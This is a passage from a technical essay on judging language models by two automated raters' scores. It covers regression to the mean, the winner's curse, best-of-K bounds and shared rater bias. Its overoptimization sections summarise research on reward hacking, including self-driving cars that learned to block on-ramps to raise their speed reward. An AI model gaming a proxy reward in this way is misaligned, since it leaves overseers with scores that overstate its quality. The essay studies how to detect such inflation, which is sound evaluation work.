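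The correlation also depends on how the evaluator selects the leading models. It is −0.46 among models in the top tenth on at least one score, but 0.07 among those in the top tenth on both. An evaluator who finds a negative correlation among leading models should therefore check how they were selected before concluding that helpfulness reduces harmlessness. Among the top tenth by total score, M would seem to have escaped a trade-off, but that trade-off appears only because the other 90 models were removed.

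### Rules for combining the scores

Adding the scores is one way to choose a model, but other rules can favour quite different ones. The example below compares three invented models with a reference response that counts as good enough. The margins are differences in reward, on the scale of the Bradley–Terry formula, and for simplicity each model has the same margins on every prompt.

| Model | Helpfulness margin | Harmlessness margin | Sum | Minimum | Chance of beating both references |
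|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4.0 | −0.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 37% |
| Y | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 57% |
| Z | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 53% |

Ranking by the sum puts X first, because its very high helpfulness margin makes up for responses that are more harmful than the reference. Ranking by the minimum scores each model only on its weaker attribute, so Z comes first and Y gains nothing from being much more helpful.

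With a safety threshold, the evaluator picks the most helpful model among those that are harmless enough, much as Safe RLHF maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harmfulness. The result depends on the threshold. At zero, X fails and Y wins. At 0.8, only Z passes, so Z wins. At −1, all three pass and X wins.

The last column comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They transform each reward before adding:

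u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Here r is the response's reward, r_ref is the reward of the reference response to the same prompt, and σ(r − r_ref) is the Bradley–Terry probability that an annotator prefers the response to the reference. Adding the logarithms of two probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum of the transformed rewards ranks responses by the chance that annotators would prefer them to the reference on both attributes. For Y, the chances are 92% on helpfulness and 62% on harmlessness, which multiply to 57%.

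Multiplying in this way requires the judgments on the two attributes to be independent for a given prompt and response. The attributes can still be correlated across responses.

The transform gives little credit for further gains on an attribute that is already good. Wang and colleagues compare one response that beats each reference with probability 0.9 to another that does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Adding their raw rewards produces a tie. But their chances of success on both attributes are 0.81 and 0.45, and the transformed sum is clearly higher for the balanced response. Unlike the minimum, the transformed sum still gives some credit for the stronger attribute, which is why it ranks Y above Z.

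It also requires choosing the references. If the harmlessness reference were one point better, Y's chance of beating both references would fall to 35% and Z's to 37%, so Z would win. Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness alone, but used estimated percentiles of the starting model's rewards when combining the two attributes. They note that the reward model's scale has no fixed zero, so a single constant reference for all prompts wouldn't work.

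Wang and colleagues trained one small reward model on helpfulness comparisons and another on harmlessness comparisons, then used both to improve a language model. They counted a response as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both attributes. The transformed sum produced more successes and more balanced scores than the best weighted sum of raw rewards. They scored the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. The same caution applies to the 57% in the table, which describes what annotators like those in the training data would prefer. If those annotators rate polished responses higher on both attributes, all of these rules will reward polish.

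A model that leads on both scores, as M does, wins under all four rules as long as it clears the safety threshold. The choice of rule still affects which models come closest. Requiring a model to lead on both scores would be a poor rule because, as *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* warns, the best all-round candidate may lead on neither. In the running example, the model with the highest sum averages about +2.0 on each score, compared with +2.5 for the leader on either list.

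### How surprising Model M is

Before looking at the results, an evaluator would have put the chance of at least one of the hundred models reaching +2.5 on both scores at 0.4% if the scores were unrelated, 2.6% if their correlation were 0.3, and nearly 10% if it were 0.6. Over the correlation's 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.47, the chance ranges from 0.9% to 5.7%.

These figures apply to a single ranking the evaluator chose in advance. Someone who looks through 20 separate sets of 100 models, each with a correlation of 0.3, should expect to find about one model that leads both lists in its set. If M attracted attention because it led both lists, the number of sets people had looked through matters as much as the correlation.

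M is still the best choice if the evaluator has only these two scores. Lewis makes this point about choosing charities and careers. The candidate with the highest estimate probably isn't the best one, but nobody can tell from the estimates which of the others is better.

A result with a 2.6% chance is evidence of rater bias over genuine quality only if it is more likely under bias. Under the score equation, the correlation of 0.3 could come entirely from general competence or entirely from shared bias. If the scores are normal, both cases give the same joint distribution of scores, and so the same 2.6% chance of a result like M's. A heavy-tailed common factor would make such results more likely, whether the factor was quality or bias. M's scores would favour bias only if the evaluator had some other reason to think that shared bias varies more between models than shared quality does, or has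 heavier tails.

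## Discounting a top score for chance and for optimisation

Model M's helpfulness score of +2.5 is probably higher than the score it would get with unlimited prompts. If the scores have a reliability of 0.8, as in the earlier example, the best estimate of that long-run score is +2.0. Allowing for optimisation is harder, because a model that developers trained or selected on a rater's scores can score highly on every new set of prompts and still be worse than its scores suggest.

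### From the observed score to the repeatable one

We can write the score equation as S = T + N, where N is the sampling noise and T = Q + B + E is everything that would recur in a new test, including rater error. Reliability is the variance of T divided by the variance of S.

The best straight-line prediction of T from S has the slope

covariance of T and S / variance of S

Because the noise is independent of T, the covariance of T and S is just the variance of T, and the slope equals the reliability. Scores are deviations from the mean of the models compared, so the line passes through zero:

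expected T = reliability × S

For M's helpfulness score this gives 0.8 × 2.5, or +2.0. The other 0.5 is what good luck typically adds to a score this high. If the harmlessness scores have a reliability of 0.6, M's +2.5 for harmlessness shrinks to +1.5. This is *regression to the mean*. A case chosen for an extreme score tends to be less extreme on a second, imperfectly correlated measure, even if the case itself hasn't changed.

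If scores are normally distributed, T varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of √(reliability × (1 − reliability)), which is 0.4 for helpfulness. M's repeatable helpfulness score therefore has a 95% range of about 1.2 to 2.8.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that the formula is exact when T and the noise N are both normally distributed, and nearly exact when T is normally distributed and N is small and bounded. The noise in an average over hundreds of prompts is close to normally distributed, so the assumption about T is more likely to be wrong. If a few models really are far ahead of the rest, an extreme score is more likely to be repeatable, and the formula discounts it too much.

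M's two high scores also support each other a little. If a model has the same score s on both attributes, the best estimate of its repeatable helpfulness score is

s × (reliability of S₁ + c) / (1 + r)

where r is the observed correlation of 0.3 and c is the covariance of the two repeatable parts. If the noise terms are independent, c is also 0.3, and M's estimates rise from 2.0 and 1.5 to 2.1 and 1.7. But if both raters scored the same responses, some of the agreement is shared luck. With the noise correlation of 0.5 used earlier, c falls to 0.16 and the estimates are 1.8 and 1.5.

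### The winner's curse

Noise averages zero across all 100 models but above zero for the model that comes first, because good luck helps a model rank first. This is called the *winner's curse*, after auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The leader among 100 models averages +2.51, of which about 0.5 is noise if the reliability is 0.8.

The usual error bars don't account for this. The noise has a standard deviation of √0.2, or about 0.45, so the standard 95% interval around M's observed score of 2.5 runs from 1.6 to 3.4. For models with that observed score, the interval contains the repeatable score only about 83% of the time, and when it misses, the repeatable score is nearly always below it.

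An evaluator who has already applied the shrinkage formula shouldn't subtract more for M being the best of 100 models. The formula gives the expected repeatable score of any model at +2.5, and under its assumptions that expectation is the same whether the model came first or fifth. The number of models does affect how likely M is to have the highest repeatable score. With 100 models, the same model leads on two measures half the time if the measures correlate at 0.91. Observed and repeatable helpfulness scores correlate at √0.8, or 0.89, so the model with the highest observed score also has the highest repeatable score a little less than half the time.

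The discount also depends on the comparison group. Suppose M is one of several versions of a base model, and the other versions average +1.5. The evaluator should then shrink M's score towards +1.5 instead of zero. Related models differ less from each other, so the reliability within the family is lower, perhaps 0.6. The estimate is then 1.5 + 0.6 × (2.5 − 1.5), or +2.1.

### Retesting

Shrinkage depends on an estimated reliability and an assumed distribution. A retest needs neither, and the procedure is simple:

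1. Fix the version of M and its settings, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing new results.
2. Draw new prompts from the same population as the old ones.
3. Generate new responses and score them with the same two raters.
4. Have other models answer the new prompts too, and compute M's score relative to them.

New responses to the old prompts would remove only part of the luck, because the old prompts may have happened to suit M. The last step is necessary because M's raw average can't be interpreted without other models' averages on the same prompts. If testing all hundred models again costs too much, a random sample of them is enough, though with 20 models the new mean has a standard error of about 0.22. A sample of only the leading models would put M on a different scale.

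If chance is the only problem, M's new helpfulness score should be about +2.0, and 95% of retests should fall between 0.8 and 3.2. The evaluator should therefore expect a drop from 2.5 to 2.0, and it isn't a sign that anything was wrong with the first test. A drop to 0.5 would be harder to explain by chance. One possible cause is that M's developers had tuned it on the original prompts.

If the retest gives +2.0, the estimate stays at +2.0, but its standard deviation falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The evaluator can report the retest score by itself as an unbiased measure of T, because nobody used scores on the new prompts to choose M.

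A retest removes luck but, like averaging over more prompts, leaves bias in place. Suppose quality accounts for 0.5 of the variance in the helpfulness scores, rater error for 0.3 and noise for 0.2, and the three are independent. By the same reasoning, a model that scored +2.5 has an expected retest score of +2.0 but an expected quality of only 0.5 × 2.5, or +1.25. The evaluator can't determine the split between quality and rater error from the scores alone, so this further discount requires outside evidence.

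### Selecting the best of K

Retesting on new prompts won't expose over-optimisation either. Lambert explains that an over-optimised model really does improve on the rater's score, and that the problem isn't memorised training data.

The simplest case is best-of-K selection, in which a developer draws K responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* gives a bound on how much the score of the chosen response overstates its quality. For one prompt, write the combined score of response k, such as the average of its helpfulness and harmlessness scores, as

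Rₖ = qₖ + b + zₖ

q is the response's quality, averaged over the two attributes in the same way. The prompt offset b is the average error on this prompt, which is the same for every response. The remaining error z averages zero but differs between responses. The bound requires z to be no more spread out, even in its tails, than a bell curve with variance v, meaning that the average of exp(λz) must be at most exp(λ²v/2) for every λ.

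The derivation takes three steps. The chosen response overstates its quality by b plus its own z, which can't exceed b plus the largest z among the K candidates. For any positive λ,

exp(λ × E[max z]) ≤ E[exp(λ × max z)] ≤ sum of E[exp(λzₖ)] ≤ K × exp(λ²v/2)

where E means the expected value. The first inequality holds because the exponential function curves upwards, and the next because the largest of several positive numbers can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

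E[max z] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v), which leads to

expected overstatement ≤ b + √(2v log K)

The logarithm is the natural one. The table uses b = 0 and v = 0.25, so the combined error has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. It compares the bound with the result when errors and quality are both normally distributed, with variances of 0.25 and 1.

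| | K = 4 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on expected overstatement | 0.83 | 1.44 |
| Expected overstatement with bell curves | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Expected gain in quality with bell curves | 0.92 | 2.10 |

The bound grows slowly, rising by a factor of only 1.7 with sixteen times as many candidates. It is also well above the typical overstatement, because it assumes the developer picked the response for its error alone, when quality also raises scores. In this example, error supplies 0.25 of a total variance of 1.25, so by the shrinkage formula a fifth of the winning response's score advantage is error and four fifths is quality.

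Simulations in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* covered 120 combinations of settings with normal errors, and the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound. With real reward models the gap was larger. When one reward model chose the best of 32 responses, the overstatement was 1.19 for responses from one small language model and 1.27 for those from another. Putting the estimated error variances into the formula gives about 3.5 and 3.8. (A separate reward model stood in for true quality, so its own errors affect these figures.)

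The same derivation applies when a developer trains 64 versions of M and releases the one with the highest average score. In this case, z is the rater error that differs between versions. The candidates needn't be independent. They can depend on earlier scores, as long as the condition on z holds at each step given everything that came before. Full training against a rater can break that condition, because each update moves the model towards responses that the rater overrates, and the errors on those responses may be much larger than the ones used to estimate v.

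### When training pursues the score too far

Gao and colleagues measured what happens in that case. Human judgments of so many responses would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked its score from the gold model. One set of experiments used reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model to raise its reward, and the other used best-of-K selection.

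As optimisation continued, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising. For best-of-K selection the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d × (α − βd)

where d measures how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original model's. It is the square root of a standard measure of difference between distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-K is log K − (K − 1)/K. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. On this curve the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of K up to 1,000 and then found that it also predicted results up to 60,000.

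One prompt in the experiment was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 responses, according to a reward model with 12 million parameters, was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes. The small reward model scored it at 0.90, far above the 0.23 it had given the sponge, but the gold model scored it at −0.34. (Individual prompts were erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.)

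Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. The noise in the shrinkage formula can't explain the fall, because if a rater's score is quality plus independent, normally distributed error, a higher score always means higher expected quality, though less than the score suggests.

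Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the problem, but the size of the language model made little difference. The gap between the two scores was almost the same for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, so M's size is no reason to skip the discount. Training without an explicit reward model is no reason to skip it either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in language models trained directly on preference pairs.

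These experiments used GPT-3 models from 2022, so their numbers shouldn't be applied to current systems. The gold model also stood in for human raters, so the results leave out any mistakes in human judgment. The qualitative finding has held up better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as important and advises checking high reward scores against human judgments not used in training.

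### Optimising against two raters

With two raters, the point where further optimisation starts to do harm can depend on both scores together. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used two automatic rewards to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measures how closely a reply's wording matches a reference reply. The other, an intent score, measures whether the reply does the same kind of thing, such as asking a question. As a stand-in for true quality, they averaged six other measures of word overlap and variety.

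When training used either reward alone, the quality measure rose and then fell. A surface fitted to the results, showing quality as a function of both rewards, peaked at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48. This peak differed from the turning points for each reward separately. Training that aimed for the joint peak worked better than training that aimed for the separate turning points, or for targets 10% higher or lower.

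Moskovitz and colleagues conclude that the correlation between the rewards moves the turning points, but they didn't compare pairs of rewards with different correlations. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the turning points differ when both rewards count. They also chose the quality measure so that it would eventually fall as either reward rose, not to match human preferences. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later tested the method with a learned reward model instead of the automatic rewards, but it used only one, so it couldn't test the effect of correlation. In M's case, a developer who found a safe stopping point for each rater separately can't assume that both points are still safe when training optimises the two scores together.

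### A correlation that holds only before optimisation

Raters' agreement with people is usually measured on ordinary responses, and it may not hold for the responses of a model optimised against those raters. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) accounts for this by defining a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a specified base model. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a model with a lower true reward than the base model.

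Their clearest example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys, so speed is a reasonable proxy for journey time. But self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway and left the cars on the ramps stuck.

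Laidlaw and colleagues also ran a language-model experiment, with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base model's true reward was 16.37. Optimising the proxy without a penalty for moving away from the base model reduced it to 9.16, even though the two rewards were correlated on the base model's responses. Adding such a penalty raised the true reward to 16.94, while the version developers normally use raised it to 16.81.

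They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations of the base model's rewards, and r is the correlation between the two rewards on the base model's responses. χ² measures how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the base model's. For best-of-K selection on one prompt, χ² is K²/(2K − 1) − 1, which is 1.3 for K = 4 and 31 for K = 64.

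In the bell-curve example above, the rater's score and quality correlate at 0.89, so the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.58 for the best of 4. For the best of 64 the bound is −0.17, so even this strong correlation doesn't guarantee any improvement. The expected gain of 2.10 in the table assumes that errors among the highest-scoring responses are like errors elsewhere. A correlation measured on ordinary responses can't establish that, because the highest-scoring responses are too rare to affect it much.

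Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter bound by finding the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. This bound raises the guarantee for the best of 4 to 0.71 but leaves the guarantee for the best of 64 at −0.17. They then train models to do as well as possible under that worst case. If the base model never produces a certain kind of response, the correlation does not limit how bad such responses might be.

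In Liu and colleagues' language-model test, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters and the true reward came from one with 8 billion. Their method gave better worst-case results than that of Laidlaw and colleagues and remained competitive on the true reward. But it needs a value for r, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose one. They tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result. In the language-model test, that value was 0.4.

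### Which raters helped to make Model M?

The evaluator needs to ask which raters, or their relatives, M's developers used to train or select it. A rater's *lineage* is the base model, preference data and annotators its makers used to produce it, and raters that share any of these are relatives. For example, the larger reward model that Wang and colleagues used to check their results is a relative of the two they had optimised, because it was trained on the same preference data.

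| What M's developers did with these raters or their relatives | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Discount for luck, and still check for bias |
| Kept the best-scoring of K versions | Also allow for an overstatement of up to √(2v log K) |
| Trained M on the scores, or on the preference data behind them | Treat the scores as weak evidence of quality until people or exact checks have judged M's own responses |
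| Unknown | Assume that they trained M on the scores |

Suppose the developers say they kept the version with the highest average of the two scores out of 64. After the discount for luck, M's repeatable scores of +2.1 and +1.7 average +1.9. If outside checks suggest that rater error in this average varies between versions with a standard deviation of 0.2, the bound is √(2 × 0.04 × log 64), or 0.58. Subtracting it gives a cautious estimate of +1.3 for M. This estimate still includes any error common to all 64 versions, such as extra credit for a house style that both raters like.

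The evaluator should check separately whether the developers optimised M against each rater. If they optimised it only against the helpfulness rater, its high harmlessness score is better evidence but still not independent, because training that exploits the helpfulness rater's bias towards polish will also raise the harmlessness score if the harmlessness rater shares that bias.

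## Why agreement between the two raters cannot settle the question

After the discount for luck, Model M's repeatable scores are about +2.1 for helpfulness and +1.7 for harmlessness. Both estimates still include rater error. Two separate raters put M at the top, but this doesn't rule out error, because a shared bias can lead both to make the same mistake. Their scores alone can't show whether they agree because of such a bias or because of M's quality.

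### Moving error into quality

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab prove this for a panel of raters that all judge the same quality. They put the raters on a common scale and write the score that rater j gives a response as

rⱼ = q + bⱼ + eⱼ

where q, bⱼ and eⱼ are the quality, prompt offset and remaining error from the best-of-K calculation, now with separate errors for each rater.

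The proof takes one step of algebra. Choose any quantity h that varies between responses and averages zero over them. Add it to the quality of each response and subtract it from every rater's error:

new quality = q + h

new error of rater j = eⱼ − h

The sum of the new quality, the new error and bⱼ is still rⱼ, because h cancels. Every score stays the same, and so does everything an evaluator could compute from the scores, including averages, correlations and rankings.

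Suppose three raters give a polished response scores of 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and a plain response to the same prompt −1.1, −0.9 and −1.0. The polished response may really be better, with a quality of +1 against −1, in which case no rater is wrong by more than 0.1. Or both responses may have a quality of 0, and every rater overrates the polished one by about 1 and underrates the plain one by about 1. Moving from the first explanation to the second changes each response's quality by h (−1 for the polished response, +1 for the plain one) and every rater's error by −h, so the scores stay the same.

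The argument holds for any number of raters. To tell genuine quality from shared bias, an evaluator needs either a measure of quality that doesn't come from the raters or an assumption about their errors.

### What disagreement measures

Agreement between raters doesn't rule out a bias they share, although evaluators often find it reassuring and treat disagreement as a warning sign. Afrin and Shihab define disagreement as the average squared distance of the raters' scores from the panel's mean. Subtracting the same amount h from every rater's error also moves the mean by h, so those distances don't change.

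Suppose each rater's error is a shared part c plus a private part u, all independent, and there are J raters. Then

variance of the error in the panel's average = variance of c + (variance of u) / J

expected disagreement = (variance of u) × (J − 1) / J

The shared part doesn't appear in the formula for disagreement at all. Two invented panels of ten raters show how misleading this can be:

| Panel | Variance of c | Variance of u | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the average |
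|---|---|---|---|---|
| All overrate polish | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Each has its own quirks | 0 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.06 |

The raters with separate quirks disagree six times as much, but their average is far more accurate because the quirks mostly cancel. (Disagreement can also be high merely because raters have different average errors bⱼ on a prompt, which don't affect which response wins.)

Averaging more raters reduces only the part of the error specific to each rater. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the average judgment of four evaluator models, including the model being trained. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers, rose at first and then fell while the average reward kept rising. A panel's average can therefore keep improving while the answers get worse. This doesn't prove that all four evaluators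 made the same mistake, since a large error in one of them could raise the average.

### Agreement as evidence in practice

*SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that respond to computer break-ins, averages scores from three language-model judges. It notes that the average is reliable only if the judges are consistent and don't share a bias. It reports that they differ mainly in strictness and that none clearly favours models from its own family. These checks can reveal a preference peculiar to one judge, but not one common to all three.

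The same work includes a more useful check by a human. A security expert graded 10 agent runs at each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores, and for 98% of the checkpoints the two sets of scores differed by at most one point. Such a check can reveal a bias that the three judges share, provided the expert doesn't share it too.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), language-model judges' ratings of other models' behaviour agreed with those models' descriptions of themselves, but human ratings of the same behaviour did not. Without the human ratings, the judges would have seemed to confirm the self-descriptions. Response length, formatting and signs of enthusiasm didn't explain the difference between the judges' and humans' ratings, so correcting the judges' scores for those features wouldn't have removed it.

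Raters can agree perfectly even if they ignore the responses. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) gives the example of a judge that always returns the same score. In its tests of seven real judges, reliability was 0.945, but responsiveness to changes in the quality they were meant to judge was only 0.319.

### When the raters judge different attributes

Afrin and Shihab's raters all aim at one quality. M's raters aim at helpfulness and harmlessness, which makes their scores harder to interpret. The same algebra still applies to the score equation, because an evaluator can add h to both Q₁ and Q₂ and subtract it from B without changing either score. But the difference between the two scores is now

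S₁ − S₂ = (Q₁ − Q₂) + (E₁ − E₂) + (N₁ − N₂)

With a single attribute, the first bracket is zero, so any disagreement beyond sampling noise must come from rater error and gives a minimum for the total error. There is no such minimum with two attributes, because accurate raters should give a helpful but reckless model different scores.

Agreement is also harder to interpret when the two raters score different qualities. If they scored the same quality, a correlation of 0.9 would rule out large errors that they don't share. But accurate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness need not correlate at all, so a correlation of 0.9 between them would mean either that the two qualities almost always go together in the models compared or that the raters share much of their error.

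### Two readings of Model M

Suppose a common component C, with a variance of 0.3, produces the whole correlation between the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Everything else in each score is independent of the other score. C appears in both scores, so its covariance with their sum is 0.6. The sum has a variance of 2.6. If the scores are normally distributed, the expected value of C for M is

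(0.6 / 2.6) × (2.5 + 2.5) = 1.15

with a 95% range of about 0.4 to 1.9. The calculation is the same whatever C represents. If C is general competence, the 1.15 belongs to M's genuine quality on both attributes. If it is a bias towards polish, the evaluator must remove it from both.

The table combines this with the earlier discount for luck, using reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and independent noise. For simplicity, it assumes the raters have no private errors.

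| | C is general competence | C is shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of C for M | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Estimated genuine helpfulness | +2.1 | +1.0 |
| Estimated genuine harmlessness | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| Share of models above that helpfulness | about 1% | about 9% |
| Share of models above that harmlessness | about 1% | about 15% |

M is outstanding under one reading and only good under the other. Both readings predict the same distribution of scores, so an evaluator who thought them equally likely before seeing the scores should still think so afterward. Testing more models would give a better estimate of the 0.3, but it wouldn't show whether the 0.3 comes from genuine quality or shared rater bias.

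C can also reflect a mixture of genuine quality and shared rater bias. If bias accounts for half the variance of C, the evaluator should subtract half of 1.15, or about 0.6, from each estimate.

The variance of the shared bias B can also be larger than the observed correlation of 0.3. If genuine helpfulness and harmlessness trade off across the models, with a covariance of −0.1, B needs a variance of 0.4 to produce that correlation. M's expected bias then rises to 1.54, and its estimated genuine quality falls to +0.6 for helpfulness and +0.2 for harmlessness. M would be close to average on harmlessness despite ranking at or near the top.

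### Separating quality from bias without labels

Zhao and colleagues are more optimistic about what scores alone can reveal. Their method, CARE, takes the scores of many judges and tries to separate quality from shared biases such as verbosity, which they call confounders. The version for continuous scores, CARE-SVD, has four steps:

1. Put the scores in a matrix with a row for each response and a column for each judge. Compute the covariances between judges and invert the covariance matrix. A zero in the inverse means that two judges have no link beyond what the other judges' scores explain.
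2. Split the inverse into a sparse part, which records a few direct links between pairs of judges, and a low-rank part, which records the influence of a few hidden factors on many judges.
3. Extract the main directions (eigenvectors) of the low-rank part. Each is a list of weights describing how strongly one hidden factor affects each judge.
4. Treat the strongest factor as quality, and combine the judges' scores using its weights.

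For yes-or-no judgments and preferences between two responses, CARE-Tensor instead divides the judges into three groups, with no direct links between the groups. It then analyses products of three scores, one from each group. This can separate factors that look mixed when judges are compared only in pairs.

CARE is consistent with the identification result because it adds assumptions about the errors. Afrin and Shihab describe such methods as complementary to outside measures of quality, and their own method combines two of those measures. CARE-SVD assumes that the hidden factors are independent, differ in strength, and affect the judges in orthogonal patterns. In the simplest case, each judge responds to only one factor. Zhao and colleagues prove that small departures from these patterns cause only small errors.

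If a bias affects every rater as strongly as quality does, its pattern across the raters is identical to that of quality, so CARE finds one factor where there are two. CARE can therefore help with biases that are stronger in some raters than in others, but not with B in the score equation, which is the same for both raters.

The method also needs more raters than M's evaluator has. Zhao and colleagues used between 11 and 20 judges, while two raters provide only one covariance to analyse. Adding several raters for each attribute and putting them all in one matrix wouldn't solve the problem, because the factor common to all of them would be C, and the evaluator still wouldn't know whether C was competence or bias.

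### How well CARE works

Zhao and colleagues report that CARE reduced error by up to 26.8% across 12 public data sets. That largest reduction was relative to majority voting on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot answers. Relative to the plain mean of the judges' scores on the same data, the reduction was about 9%. Across the six data sets with numerical ratings, the average reduction relative to the plain mean, calculated from the published errors, was about 15%, ranging from 5% for summaries to 33% for Yelp reviews.

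Two of the other data sets are closer to M's case. They contain pairs of responses with human judgments of which is better overall and which is safer. CARE-SVD agreed with the people less often than the plain mean, at 69.1% against 72.6% for overall quality and 69.0% against 71.7% for safety. CARE-Tensor did better than the plain mean on both, at 77.9% and 73.1%. In the one preference prompt they print, Zhao and colleagues ask judges which response helps the user more overall and mention safety as only one consideration, so the safety result may partly reflect a mismatch between that question and the human safety labels.

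They also tested CARE on an existing data set in which GPT-4 had added emojis or a fake citation to answers without changing the content. Emojis moved the plain mean by 0.51 points on a 10-point scale and CARE's score by 0.38. For fake citations, the changes were 0.33 and 0.23. CARE reduced the effect of these additions by only a little over a quarter.

Zhao and colleagues used some labels to get these gains. They set aside 15% of the data, with known answers, to choose the method's settings.

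### When the strongest factor is not quality

The whole method depends on step 4. The reasoning is that quality affects nearly all judges, while most confounders are weaker or affect only a few. Zhao and colleagues tested this by treating each factor as quality in turn. They found more than one factor in four of the six data sets with numerical ratings, and treating the strongest as quality gave the lowest error in all four.

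In another test, the experimenters started with a panel of ten language-model judges and added two human annotators and two simple programs that responded to length or keywords. CARE gave the programs low weights on the strongest factor, 0.10 and 0.04, and gave each human about 0.34. The length-sensitive program dominated a separate factor. But this is an easy case, because the experimenters built the bias into two of the 14 judges. It doesn't show what happens when nearly all the judges have the same bias.

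If four of ten raters respond to quality and six to polish, all equally strongly, the six produce the stronger factor. CARE-SVD would then treat polish as quality and build its combined score from the wrong raters.

Zhao and colleagues confirmed the danger in a simulation. They generated 36 scores per item, 24 of which depended only on a confounder, nine only on quality and three on both. As the confounder grew stronger, the accuracy of CARE-SVD fell towards that of guessing. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but the researchers had given it the correct grouping of the scores and used a small labelled set to identify which of its results represented quality.

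When the strongest factor may not be quality, they suggest two alternatives. One is to choose the factor that affects many judges about equally. This would help against a quirk of a few judges, but a bias they all share would pass the test as easily as quality. The other is to collect a small set of human ratings and choose the factor that best agrees with them. This is more promising for M, but it depends on evidence from outside the raters, as the identification result requires.

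### Do better combination rules help?

Afrin and Shihab compared CARE-SVD with five other methods of combining raters. A very small language model, SmolLM2-360M, wrote 32 answers to each GSM8K problem, and five reward models scored them. Each method then picked one answer per problem, and an exact check showed whether it was correct. For 44 of the 120 test problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct.

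| Rule | Correct picks out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single rater | 9 |
| CARE-SVD | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Minimum of the five scores | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on the covariance of the errors | 13 |

No rule was clearly better than the plain mean, and a difference of one to three problems could easily be chance. For CARE-SVD, the 95% interval runs from 5 percentage points worse than the mean to 3 points better. Using all five raters beat using a single rater by 2.8 points, averaged over the five possible choices of rater (interval 0.3 to 5.8). The average of the five also overstated the chosen answer's quality less than the best single rater did.

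The comparison is too limited to show that CARE never helps. It covers one task, and the language model solved only 3% of the items, so there were few correct answers for any rule to find. It also used five raters to choose among many answers to the same problem, whereas Zhao and colleagues used larger panels to estimate the ratings of ordinary responses. But even the best rules missed the correct answer in 31 of the 44 problems that had one among the candidates, and the researchers could tell only because GSM8K comes with an answer key.

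## Where shared bias comes from and how large it is

Two raters can make the same mistake because they have something in common, such as a base model, preference data or annotators. Raters that share none of these can still both overrate a surface feature, such as length or a confident tone. In one experiment, errors overlapped so much that nine language-model judges from seven families provided only about as much information as two independent judges. But researchers have mostly measured shared error among raters that judge the same quality, so their figures aren't direct estimates of the bias that Model M's helpfulness and harmlessness raters share.

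### The same base model

A reward model retains some of what its base model learned from its original training text, even after being trained on preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They wrote 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked for the worst thing instead, and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer.

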